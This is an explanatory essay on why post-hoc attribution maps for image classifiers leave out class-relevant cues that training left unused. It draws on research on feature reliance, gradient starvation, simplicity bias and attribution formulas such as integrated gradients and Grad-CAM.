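# Why attribution maps leave out features that a classifier has learned to ignore

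## What an attribution map answers, and what it is often asked

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" and "cat", or "Alzheimer's disease" and "mild cognitive impairment". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic governed by millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure runs through many images that people have labelled and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the scores. The trained network often classifies very well but is very hard to interpret. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) observe in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* that the weights have no counterpart in the phenomenon under study, so inspecting them one by one reveals almost nothing about why the network classified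 a particular scan as "diseased".

An attribution map is the usual way around this difficulty. It assigns each part of an input a score meant to measure how much that part contributed to the model's output, and people usually view the scores as a heat map over the image. Most attribution methods are post-hoc, meaning they compute the map after training and without changing the model. Some calculate how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others use activity in the network's later layers, or cover one patch of the image at a time and record how the score changes. In every case the map comes from a second procedure applied to the classifier, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) concludes from this that the map may not reflect how the model reached its output.

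Attribution maps often have gaps. On a photograph of a dog, the map may mark the face but not the tail. On a brain scan, it may mark one damaged region but not others that the disease is known to affect. Sometimes a gap appears because the method for computing the map is poor. But a gap can also be accurate, because the classifier may never have learned to rely on the missing feature.

### One patient, two questions

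A classifier might be trained to tell patients with brain lesions from healthy people, using scans in which almost every patient has a lesion in one particular spot and only some have lesions elsewhere. A network can then classify nearly every scan correctly by responding to that spot alone. If a patient's scan shows three lesions, an attribution map may therefore mark only one.

The map is correct and complete as a record of which parts of this image the model used, because the model used only one lesion. But three lesions distinguish the image's class, so a reader who uses the map to find them will miss two.

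A *cue* is any property of the input that carries information about the class, such as a shape, a colour or a lesion. A cue is *class-relevant* when it is statistically associated with the class in the data, whether or not a given model uses it. A map is *faithful* when it marks what the model uses and nothing else. The three-lesion patient's map is faithful even though it leaves out two class-relevant cues.

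Someone auditing a model wants to know which features the model used. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) recounts a well-known case from 2019 in which maps for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared more often in one class than in the other. Auditors hope to catch this kind of fault, which would have been harder to see if the maps had also highlighted the mane and legs because they are typical of horses.

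A scientist or clinician studying a disease usually wants a map of everything the disease has done to one person's brain. Such maps could help researchers sort patients into subtypes and help doctors judge how far the illness has gone. For these people a missing lesion is an error, and they have no particular interest in the classifier. Freiesleben and colleagues describe a difference in attitude between the auditor, who distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or norms, and the scientist, who trusts the model and hopes to learn from it. They insist that the two goals "must not be conflated", though they also want scientists to audit a model before learning anything from it.

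People often conflate these two questions, understandably, because the tools built for auditing a model are the ones they have to hand. Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, separate showing the evidence for a class in an image from explaining a model's decision. They note that the most common approach to the first task is to train a classifier and apply a post-hoc explanation method to it.

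### The claim and its two steps

In *Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs*, Baumgartner, Koch and colleagues (2017) argue that neural network training "may be working in opposition to the goal of visual attribution". They define their task as "detecting and visualising evidence of a particular category in an image". Researchers already knew, they write, that classifiers base decisions on certain salient regions and not on the whole object, and recent work had indicated that training compresses the input. They infer that a classifier may ignore a weak feature when a stronger one carries the same information about the class. If a scan contains several lesions, some of them may then have no influence on the result, and a map derived from the classifier may not reveal them.

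That is a hedged inference, which Baumgartner and colleagues supported with a demonstration on synthetic images. In *ICAM* (2020), Bass, da Silva and colleagues made the claim with less hedging. They argued that post-hoc methods depend on an already trained network and will do poorly if that network learned to focus only on the most salient features of a class, such as a dog's face but not its tail. They added that this is common with classification networks. They cited Baumgartner and colleagues for the failure of post-hoc methods to find every feature, so their statement of the problem relies on the earlier paper. The dog example is only an illustration, as neither team ran an experiment on dogs.

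In *On Feature Relevance in Image-based Prediction Models*, Konukoglu, Ganz and colleagues (2013) had already tested, though not with neural networks, whether the brain regions that a predictive model selects are all the regions that carry information about a disease. They trained two kinds of model to separate 180 Alzheimer's patients from 180 healthy controls by the thickness of the cortex at 10,242 points on the left hemisphere. Then they deleted the points that mattered most to the model, retrained it on the rest, and repeated this. Prediction stayed significantly better than chance until 66 per cent of the points had been removed for one model and 75 per cent for the other. Neighbouring points have similar thickness, and the team had smoothed the measurements, so some of the information left after each deletion was probably a near copy of what had been removed. Even so, the points the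 model first selected were far from all the informative ones.

The claim has two steps, and either can fail without the other.

1. Training leaves the network with no dependence on some class-relevant cue. The likely victim is a *secondary cue*, one that predicts the class but is weaker than another cue in the same images, harder to learn, or redundant with it.
2. A post-hoc map computed from that network gives the cue little or no score, because the cue had no part in producing the output.

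The first step is about training and data, and the second is about how maps are calculated. A heat map that leaves out the tail does not establish the first step, since the classifier may use the tail and the map may have failed to mark it. If both steps hold, a better post-hoc method will not make the tail appear, because a more faithful method will leave it out more reliably.

### Reliance and the shuffling test

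The claim that a classifier ignores the tail needs a measurable definition. The standard test goes back to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) gave it a formal definition. The test measures the trained model's loss, the average penalty for its errors, on a set of labelled cases. It then shuffles one cue across the cases, leaving everything else unchanged, and measures the loss again without retraining the model. Shuffling preserves the mix of values (there are as many long tails as before) but breaks the link between the cue and the label. The model's *reliance* on the cue is how far its performance falls.

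Fisher and colleagues express this as a ratio:

reliance = loss with the cue shuffled ÷ loss with the cue intact

A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that the loss doubles. Suppose a classifier of dogs and cats gets 5 per cent of photographs wrong. It gets 40 per cent wrong when the animals' faces are swapped at random, but still only 5 per cent when the tails are swapped instead. If the loss is the error rate, the classifier's reliance is 8 on faces and 1 on tails, however distinctive dogs' tails may be.

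Reliance is a property of a model, and two models that agree on every real case can differ in how much they rely on an input. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give a small example. Two inputs, X₁ and X₂, are exact copies of each other, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the outcome equals both. One model predicts with X₂ alone, and another takes the average of X₁ and X₂. Both are perfect on any case that can occur. Shuffling X₁ leaves the first model's squared error at 0 but raises the second's to 0.5. (Reliance is measured here as a difference in error instead of a ratio, because the original error is zero.) The first model therefore has no reliance on X₁, even though X₁ predicts the outcome perfectly.

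A model's reliance on a class-relevant cue can be zero, and its reliance on an irrelevant one can also be large. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model subtracts one of two identical inputs from the other, and neither input is related to the outcome. The difference is always zero, so the inputs don't affect the loss until one of them is shuffled, which raises the expected loss from 1 to 3.

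Cues in photographs, such as dogs' tails, are harder to swap between examples than columns in a spreadsheet. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) describes a workable substitute, which is to suppress one kind of cue at a time and measure how much classification suffers. For example, cutting the picture into patches and rearranging them disrupts shape, and converting it to greyscale removes colour. An older method pastes the texture of one class onto the shape of another to see which one the classification follows. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that this shows which cue dominates when the two disagree, but not how much ordinary recognition depends on either. The network's intermediate layers may also still encode the cue that doesn't dominate. From here on, "unused" means that a cue makes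 no difference to the output.

Clark and colleagues compared attribution maps with what amounts to a shuffling test. They took 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs and put a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs but only 20 per cent of the cats. A network trained on these images scored 0.92 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On test images where the watermark appeared on half of each class, the score fell to 0.79, so the network clearly relied on it. Networks trained with the watermark spread evenly across both classes showed no such fall. Yet five popular attribution methods marked the watermark strongly for all the networks, including those trained without any watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in that area's attribution score, while whether the watermark had carried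 information about the class explained at most 3 per cent. Maps of this sort follow whatever stands out in the picture, so they serve both the auditor and the scientist poorly. The 2019 watermark discovery therefore looks weaker, since a model that did not rely on the watermark might have produced a similar map.

### The same distinction in feature selection

Statisticians had separated the two questions well before heat maps became common. *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* (Nilsson, Peña and colleagues, 2007) discusses gene expression data, where each patient has activity levels for thousands of genes and a label of "healthy" or "diseased". Analysts would pick the genes that best predicted the label and then look for biological meaning in them, which Nilsson and colleagues thought was a mistake. Transcription factors, which are proteins that regulate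 other genes, are often involved in cancer, but they predict the label poorly because they are often present in amounts too small for the instruments to measure well.

So they defined two problems. *Minimal-optimal* selection looks for the smallest set of features that allows the best possible classification. *All-relevant* selection looks for every feature that is related to the class. The definitions rest on two grades of relevance that come from earlier work:

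- A feature is *strongly relevant* if it carries information about the class that all the other features together do not supply.
- A feature is *weakly relevant* if it is not strongly relevant, but does carry information about the class given some smaller group of the other features, or given none.

Weak relevance is thus about redundancy. A weakly relevant feature can be a good predictor.

Nilsson and colleagues give an example in which the best possible classifier ignores features that predict the class well on their own. There are ten features in five pairs. The first member of each pair equals the class, coded as +1 or −1, plus random noise, and the second equals the first plus more noise. Used alone, a first member would classify about 93 per cent of cases correctly and a second member about 86 per cent. But the second adds nothing once the first is known, so the best possible classifier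 adds up the five first members, checks the sign, and gives the other five features no weight. Nilsson and colleagues proved more generally that if the data are noisy enough for every combination of feature values to be possible, the minimal-optimal set contains only strongly relevant features. They also trained a standard linear classifier on samples of 10 to 100 cases, and it made more errors with all ten features than with only the five first members.

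For the first step of the claim, this means that dropping a redundant cue need not be a defect of training, since a perfect learner would do the same. *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest* (Kursa and Rudnicki, 2011) cites an example of exact redundancy, a benchmark called Madelon whose twenty relevant features are five coordinates and fifteen combinations of them. Any one of the twenty can be recovered from the others, so none is strongly relevant, and many subsets of them would work equally well for a classifier.

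Finding every relevant feature is much harder than finding a minimal set. Given plenty of data, dropping each feature in turn and checking whether accuracy falls is enough to find the minimal set, so thirty features need thirty checks. Finding the full set requires checking each feature with every possible group of the others, since it may be informative only given a particular group. Nilsson and colleagues proved that there is no general shortcut, because for any feature and any group of the others, some noisy distribution exists in which the feature is informative given exactly that group and no other. With thirty features, each one has more than 500 million groups to check, and even a small image has thousands of pixels. Faster methods exist under further assumptions, which hold, for instance, when all the variables are jointly Gaussian. One of them tests each feature against the class,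 then tests the rest against the features already found, and repeats until it finds no more.

All of this describes an ideal classifier. Kursa and Rudnicki note that real algorithms cannot use all the information in the data and may fail to find some of the relevant features. A neural network trained on a few thousand scans could drop a strongly relevant cue, or keep a redundant one that it could in theory do without. The cues it drops depend on how training proceeds.

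## How training leaves a predictive cue unused

A classifier loses nothing by ignoring a redundant cue, as in the paired features of Nilsson and colleagues, but many secondary cues add information. A dog's tail may be visible when its face is turned away, and a patient whose hippocampus looks normal may have damage elsewhere. To see why a network would ignore such a cue, it helps to first work out what the network would gain by using it.

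### What a weaker cue is worth

Suppose there are two equally common classes and two cues, each of which points to one class or the other. One cue is right 95 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. The cues are conditionally independent, which means that within a class, knowing whether one cue is right doesn't help predict whether the other is.

When the cues agree, the odds that they are right are 19 × 4 = 76 to 1, or a probability of 0.99. When they disagree, the odds favour the stronger cue by 19 ÷ 4 = 4.75 to 1, or a probability of 0.83. The best guess is therefore always the class that the stronger cue indicates, so adding the weaker cue doesn't reduce the classifier's error rate below 5 per cent.

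Training usually minimises *cross-entropy* rather than the error rate. The penalty for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. A network that assigns its chosen class a probability of 99 per cent when the cues agree and 83 per cent when they disagree has a lower average penalty than one that always assigns 95 per cent. The lowest average penalty is 0.199 with the stronger cue alone and 0.160 with both, about a fifth less, so an ideal learner with enough data would use the weaker cue too.

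A shuffling test that tracks only accuracy can miss a cue that alters the network's output on every image. If a network uses both cues optimally, shuffling the weaker one leaves the error rate at 5 per cent. That gives a reliance of 1, the same value as for a cue the network ignores. But the same shuffle raises the cross-entropy from 0.160 to 0.249, a reliance of 1.56.

Using a weaker cue lowers a network's loss, provided that the cue adds predictive information. If real networks ignore such cues, the reason must be how they learn.

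### The compression argument

Baumgartner and colleagues pointed to evidence that training compresses the input. The best-known source for this idea is *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), by Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby. They measured the *mutual information* between each layer of a network and the input, and between each layer and the label. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their networks were tiny, with layers narrowing from 12 units to 2, and each input was a string of 12 binary digits, so there were only 4,096 possible inputs.

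They saw two phases. In a short first phase the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer second phase they lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. They argued that the trained layers end up close to an ideal called the *information bottleneck*. This is the representation T of an input X with label Y that minimises

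I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y)

where I stands for mutual information and β sets how much a bit about the label is worth compared with the cost of keeping a bit about the input.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the two phases with the original code, then changed only the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. The original networks used tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. The second phase disappeared when they used ReLU, a more common choice in practice, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

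The discrepancy comes from how both teams measured information. In a network without random noise, the mutual information between the input and a layer is generally infinite, so the researchers sorted each unit's activity into bins to get a finite number. As the weights of a tanh network grow, nearly all of a unit's activity lands in the two end bins, and the measured information falls, although the network itself contains no bins. Saxe and colleagues also removed the randomness from training by using the whole dataset for every adjustment, and the tanh networks compressed as before. Some of their networks classified new cases well without compressing, and others compressed but overfitted.

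Their tests did support a narrower kind of compression. They trained a linear network on 100 inputs, 70 of which had no effect on the correct output. The network's information about those 70 inputs rose at first and then fell, while it was still learning from the other 30. This is good evidence that networks discard information about irrelevant inputs, but it doesn't show that they discard relevant cues such as a tail or a lesion.

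Even if the original theory were right, it would not determine which of two relevant cues a network drops. Suppose that face and tail each identify a dog perfectly. If one network reads only the face, another averages the evidence from face and tail, and both compress their input to one bit, the bottleneck formula scores them equally.

The formula does distinguish between the 95 and 80 per cent cues, but the result depends on β. Keeping the weaker cue as well as the stronger one means storing about 0.78 more bits, only 0.06 of which add information about the class, so the formula favours keeping the weaker cue only if β is large. Compression is therefore weak support for the claim about attribution maps, because it concerns how much information a network keeps rather than which parts of the image the information comes from.

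### Gradient starvation

A better explanation follows from the slope of the cross-entropy loss. For two classes, let the *margin* m of a training example be the network's output in favour of the correct class, so that a large positive margin means a confident correct answer. The loss on that example is log(1 + e^(−m)), and gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the size of its slope:

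error signal = 1 ÷ (1 + e^m)

An untrained network has margins near 0 and an error signal of about 0.5. Once it has learned a strong cue well enough to give a margin of 4, the signal is about 0.018, or about 28 times weaker. The network learns every other cue in that example from the same signal, so it learns any cue it has not yet picked up very slowly, however informative that cue is.

A linear model with two cues illustrates the effect. Both cues are always right, but one is four times as large as the other, like a bright patch beside a faint one. Each weight grows in proportion to the size of its cue. A cue's contribution to the margin is its weight times its size, so the bright cue's contribution grows 16 times as fast. When the margin reaches 4, the bright cue supplies 3.76 of it and the faint cue 0.24. The faint cue alone would also have reached 4, but it would have taken 17 times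 as long.

The faint cue still ends up making a small contribution. Starvation is also milder when the strong cue is sometimes wrong, because the error signal stays large on those examples. It is most severe when the strong cue is right on almost every training example. If a linear model has fitted the 95 per cent cue from earlier as well as it can, the error signal is 0.95 on the 5 per cent of examples where that cue is wrong. The overall push towards the 80 per cent cue is then still about a fifth of what it was at the start, which is enough for the model to learn that cue eventually.

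Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* to describe how common features can stop a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones. Training sums the gradients from all the examples, so the network learns the common features first. Their proofs rest on strong assumptions, including that a straight boundary separates the classes.

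Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a more general result. Their "features" are mathematical directions, which they compute from the way the untrained network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. Each direction has a strength. One feature starves another if increasing its strength lowers the trained network's response to the other. For two features, they proved that this happens under two conditions:

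- The features have unequal strengths, in which case the stronger starves the weaker.
- Their learning is coupled, which roughly means that the same examples contain both.

If the strengths are equal, or if each feature belongs to its own example, the equations separate and each feature develops independently. The proof also assumes two classes, a penalty on large weights, and a network so wide that its output stays close to a linear function of its weights throughout training. It describes the end point of training, so under these assumptions longer training does not undo the suppression of the weaker feature. The theorem gives only the sign of the effect, so the response to the weaker feature need not fall to zero. Its features are mathematical directions, which need not match anything a person would recognise as a cue.

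Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated the effect with two crescent-shaped clouds of points and a network of 500 hidden units. When the crescents interlocked, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and vertical positions of the points. When a slight shift left a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through, the network separated the classes by horizontal position and ignored the vertical. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation (techniques for preventing overfitting) made no difference. The team also noted that ignoring the other features can protect a network from overfitting if new data contain the same dominant feature. A developer who cares only about accuracy may therefore have no reason to intervene.

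### Simple cues and complex ones

Some cues are harder to learn because of their form, even when they are strong, frequent and always right. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using artificial data in which every cue predicted the class perfectly. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. One was a *linear* cue, which lay between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one cut at zero separated them. The other 49 were *slab* cues, along which the two classes occupied five alternating bands, so a classifier needed four cuts to separate them. Shah and colleagues defined a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs.

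They trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on these data and then ran the shuffling test on each type of cue. Shuffling the linear cue reduced the networks' score from 1.0 to 0.5, the level of guessing. Shuffling all 49 slab cues at once left the score at 1.0 and the distribution of the networks' raw outputs essentially unchanged, so the networks were no less confident when 49 of the 50 cues pointed to random classes. This rules out an effect of the slab cues on the output that didn't show up in accuracy.

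The networks could learn the slab cues. When the team removed the linear cue, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100 per cent accuracy with the slab cues alone. But even with 249 slab cues and one linear cue, a network with 2,000 hidden units used only the linear cue. In another dataset, the simplest cue had five bands and the rest had seven. The networks used only the five-band cue, which they had ignored when a linear cue was present.

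Shah and colleagues also proved that when a network with one hidden layer is trained on data with a linear cue, a three-band cue and many inputs of pure noise, its weights on the linear cue exceed those on the three-band cue by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. The weights on the three-band cue barely change from their random starting values. A likely reason is that the three-band cue has the same average value in both classes, so at the start of training it doesn't push the weights consistently in either direction. Learning the linear cue soon removes the error signal that might have let the network learn the three-band cue.

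For an image test, the team combined pictures from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Every image in one class had a zero above a photograph of a car, and every image in the other had a one above a photograph of a truck. To a person, the car or truck is probably the most obvious thing in the picture. Four widely used image classifiers, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, all reached 100 per cent accuracy. Shuffling the digits destroyed their performance, but shuffling the photographs had no effect. Yet the photographs were highly informative, since one of the four networks could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had only the photographs to use.

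In all these datasets, the networks could ignore the complex cues without losing accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which ignoring them did reduce accuracy. They added noise to the linear cue so that it classified only 95 per cent of examples correctly, and combined it with seven-band cues that were each 100 per cent accurate. Networks of six sizes, with carefully tuned training settings, scored about 95 per cent on new examples and fell to 50 per cent when the team shuffled the linear cue. Without the noisy cue in the data, the same networks learned the seven-band cues and scored 100 per cent.

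The networks scored between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent on their own training examples, which suggests how this happened. Those scores are well above what the noisy cue allows, so the networks had presumably memorised most of the exceptions. In the linear model above, the strong cue's mistakes kept the model learning the weaker cue. A large network can instead memorise the examples that the strong cue gets wrong, which removes their error signal without the network learning anything general from them.

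*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to a broad family of datasets in which the cues are conditionally independent and only one separates the classes with a single cut. The paper showed that, under some technical conditions, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer ends up depending on that cue alone if training converges.

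They found something similar in photographs. They passed the images through a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a small network on the 2,048 numbers it produced for each image. The small network was 93 per cent accurate on a task with two classes, and a single direction in the 2,048-dimensional space largely determined its output. When they kept an image's value along that direction and took everything else from another image, accuracy was still 90 per cent. When they swapped only the value along that direction, accuracy fell to 50 per cent. A new network trained on the remaining directions still classified well, so the first small network had not used all the useful evidence. Because the directions are abstract, the result does not show which visible parts of the photographs went unused.

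### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured a cue's difficulty by how easily it can be decoded from an untrained network. This measure works on pictures, such as images of dogs or brain scans, for which we don't know how many cuts each cue requires. They generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. To find out what a network encodes, they froze it, recorded the activity in one of its later layers and trained a linear classifier to recover the shape, texture or colour from that activity. The accuracy of this linear classifier is the cue's *decodability*.

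Networks with random weights already encoded colour, shape and texture to some degree, with colour the most decodable and texture the least. Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on images in which two of these cues always went together. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezium orange, so either cue was enough to determine the label.

The trained networks encoded one cue more strongly than the other. After AlexNet, an early image classifier, was trained on matched shapes and colours, colour was almost perfectly decodable and shape much less so. After training on matched shapes and textures, shape was more decodable than texture. ResNet-50 showed the same order, which was also the order before training.

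Training sometimes reduced the network's ability to represent the weaker cue, even though that cue predicted the label perfectly. In two of AlexNet's layers, shape was less decodable after training than it had been in the random network. Texture also became less decodable in one layer when it was paired with shape.

When one cue determined the label and another was only partly correlated with it, the networks generally encoded the second cue no better after training than before, and often worse. Training slightly improved the encoding of the second cue only when the two cues matched in 90 per cent of images.

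The drop in decodability does not prove that shape had no influence on the output. To test directly whether a model relies on a cue, Hermann and Lampinen used strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string contained an easy cue, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half contained a hard cue, which depends on whether two digits are the same. The hard cue matched the label 90 per cent of the time, and they varied how often the easy cue did.

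When the easy cue was only slightly better than chance, the networks relied on the hard one. As the easy cue improved, they switched to it too soon. At 80 per cent accuracy, it already had more influence than the hard cue, which was 90 per cent accurate. The hard cue could be reliably decoded only when the networks were using it, and more powerful decoders recovered little more. This matches the result on Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset, except that here the reliance shifted gradually from one cue to the other. These networks had only 256 training examples, which matters a good deal.

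### Exceptions and the amount of data

Networks do learn complex cues when the simple ones don't fully determine the answer. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, combined digits and photographs much as Shah and colleagues had, but let each digit narrow the answer to two classes instead of one. For example, an image with the digit 1 could be a car or a cat, and only the photograph showed which.

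The trained network first used the digit to narrow the choice to two labels, then used the photograph to choose between them. Given new combinations, such as a 1 with a photograph of a dog, it chose "car" or "cat" for 99.7 per cent of the images with that digit, and it labelled 99 per cent of the dogs "cat". Du scored how consistently the photograph determined the choice within each pair, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 100. The network scored 93.65, but the score was only 0.93 when Du made the digit alone determine the label. The photographs were equally complex in both cases, so the score fell because the digit was now sufficient.

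Du warns that such clean results may be hard to find outside synthetic data. Still, they suggest checking how many patients in a set of medical scans lack the most common lesion. A network cannot use that lesion to classify these patients, so training on their scans can push it to learn other signs of the disease. If there are only a few such patients, the network may memorise them instead.

How many exceptions it takes is a question about the size of the dataset. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to calculate it. Their "compression" is different from that of Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, and does not involve a network losing information about its inputs during training. It refers to the shortest way of writing down the labels of a dataset, given the images. One can write down a model that predicts the labels and then the corrections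 to its predictions:

total cost = bits to describe the model + N × average bits of correction per example

where N is the number of training examples. A complex cue requires a longer description, which is a fixed cost. If it predicts better, it saves some bits on every example. The best choice therefore switches from the simple cue to the complex one when

N = extra bits to describe the model ÷ bits saved per example

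Adding the 80 per cent cue to the 95 per cent cue saves about 0.056 bits per example. If the weaker cue takes 1,000 extra bits to describe, adding it becomes worthwhile at around 18,000 examples. A fully redundant cue saves nothing, so no amount of data makes it worthwhile.

Marty and colleagues tested whether networks behave like this. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller than 5. In one version, the digit's colour gave the right answer 75 per cent of the time and its shape always did. Small networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had many. In another version, shape was right 85 per cent of the time, but the images also carried a watermark that showed how to interpret the colours. A network could do better than shape allowed by using the watermarks, but it had to learn 100 different patterns to do so. Networks relied on shape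 when the dataset was of intermediate size and switched to the watermark when it was large.

Across many variations of the two tasks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Adding noise to the colour cue made the switch happen earlier, and adding more watermark patterns delayed it. The theory predicts what happens when cues compete, but its predictions depend on measurements the team made by training networks on each cue alone and recording how much data they needed to learn it. The theory also assumes that a network either fully uses a cue or ignores it, while the real networks shifted gradually and used a mixture of cues near the switching point.

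This is consistent with Shah and colleagues' results on their noisy dataset, where the networks did not use the complex seven-band cues despite having enough examples to learn them when no simpler cue was available. Displacing a simple cue that is already 95 per cent accurate takes more data, because the complex cues can improve predictions only in the cases that the simple cue gets wrong or leaves uncertain.

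### From synthetic data to large models

Most of this evidence comes from data designed to contain one very easy cue and one or more difficult ones. Ordinary photographs contain many cues of intermediate difficulty, few of which always predict the class. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, examined a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in the usual way. They extracted 10,000 features from its second-to-last layer and rated a feature as more complex the later the layer at which it became readable. Simple features included colours, lines and blurred backgrounds. Ears, whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex.

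The network had learned these complex features, which is evidence against the claim that networks trained on real images use only the simplest cue. But it learned them later in training, and they tended to contribute less to its output. After the first pass through the data, a feature's complexity was unrelated to its importance, but by the ninetieth pass, simpler features clearly had more influence. An animal's ears or tail might therefore affect such a network's output, but less than its colouring would.

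This method can only find features that the network has. A cue that training left out altogether would not appear among the 10,000, so the study may understate how much a network ignores. The study also covers only one network, which is small by current standards.

None of these experiments involved training a model on the scale of today's leading systems. The theories suggest that a larger and more varied dataset should make a model more likely to learn complex cues, because it contains more cases in which the easiest cue fails and more examples over which the benefit of a complex cue can outweigh its added complexity. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general collection of data, makes complex cues easier to learn afterwards. Large pretrained models probably encode many cues that a small network trained from scratch would miss.

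The final classifier may still not use those cues. Morwani and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a specific task, may use only some of what the model has learned, as in their experiment with a frozen ResNet-50. A hospital that adapts a large model to its own scans could end up with a classifier that responds to very little of what the model can detect.

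Classifiers most plausibly neglect secondary cues when they are trained from scratch on small datasets with one dominant cue, as in much of medical imaging. Konukoglu and colleagues, for example, had 360 scans. If the formula of Marty and colleagues holds for such data, a cue that saves 0.056 bits per scan would save about 20 bits in total, so it would be worth learning only if a network could encode it in that many bits or fewer.

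## Why an unused cue receives no attribution

When a classifier has learned to ignore a secondary cue, the cue never affects its output. The main formulas for attribution maps look very different, but they all give such a cue zero. A small example with two cues shows why.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. One cue, x₁, always equals y. The other, x₂, equals y with probability 0.9 and −y otherwise. The trained model is

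f(x) = x₁

and a positive output means class +1. This model is never wrong, and shuffling x₂ has no effect on it, so it has no reliance on x₂. Yet x₂ alone predicts the label 90 per cent of the time. In terms of photographs, x₁ could be a dog's face and x₂ its tail. The input to explain is x = (1, 1), where both cues point to class +1.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The size of a pixel's weight then measures its importance. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but close to any given image a linear function approximates its class score S. The weights of that function are the gradient, and their sizes make up the map:

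score of pixel i = |∂S/∂xᵢ|, evaluated at the image

The calculation takes a network, an image and a class, and returns one number per pixel (for colour images, the largest value across the colour channels). Each number measures how fast the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂, has a slope of 1 in x₁ and 0 in x₂, so its map is (1, 0).

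Gradients only describe what happens very close to the image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a tiny network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, although the input is entirely responsible for the output. Their solution, *integrated gradients*, compares the image with a baseline x′ that represents the absence of any cue, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

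IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the tiny network, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half. The score is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call *completeness*.

For the two-cue model with a baseline of (0, 0), the slope is 1 in x₁ and 0 in x₂ at every point on the line, so the map is again (1, 0). Completeness requires the scores to sum to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). The score for x₁ already equals that difference, so the score for x₂ must be 0.

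### Class activation mapping and occlusion

Class activation mapping works on convolutional networks, whose layers produce *feature maps*. A feature map is a grid, usually coarser than the image, that records where some learned pattern appears. The networks that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) used in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* add up each of the last layer's feature maps over all positions, multiply each total by a weight for the class, and sum the results to get the class score. The class activation map uses the same weights but keeps the positions separate:

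M(p) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p)

Here Aₖ(p) is the value of feature map k at position p, and wₖ is that map's weight for the class. The output is a small grid (14 by 14 in two of their networks), which they enlarged to the size of the image.

An image classifier analogous to f(x) = x₁ would have a face detector with weight 1 and a tail detector with weight 0. On a photograph that shows both a face and a tail, the attribution map is positive at the face and zero at the tail, however strongly the tail detector responds.

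Grad-CAM, a popular extension, works on a wider range of networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution formulas, gives each feature map's weight as the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, averaged over positions. If a feature map has no effect on the score, its gradient is zero and it drops out of the sum.

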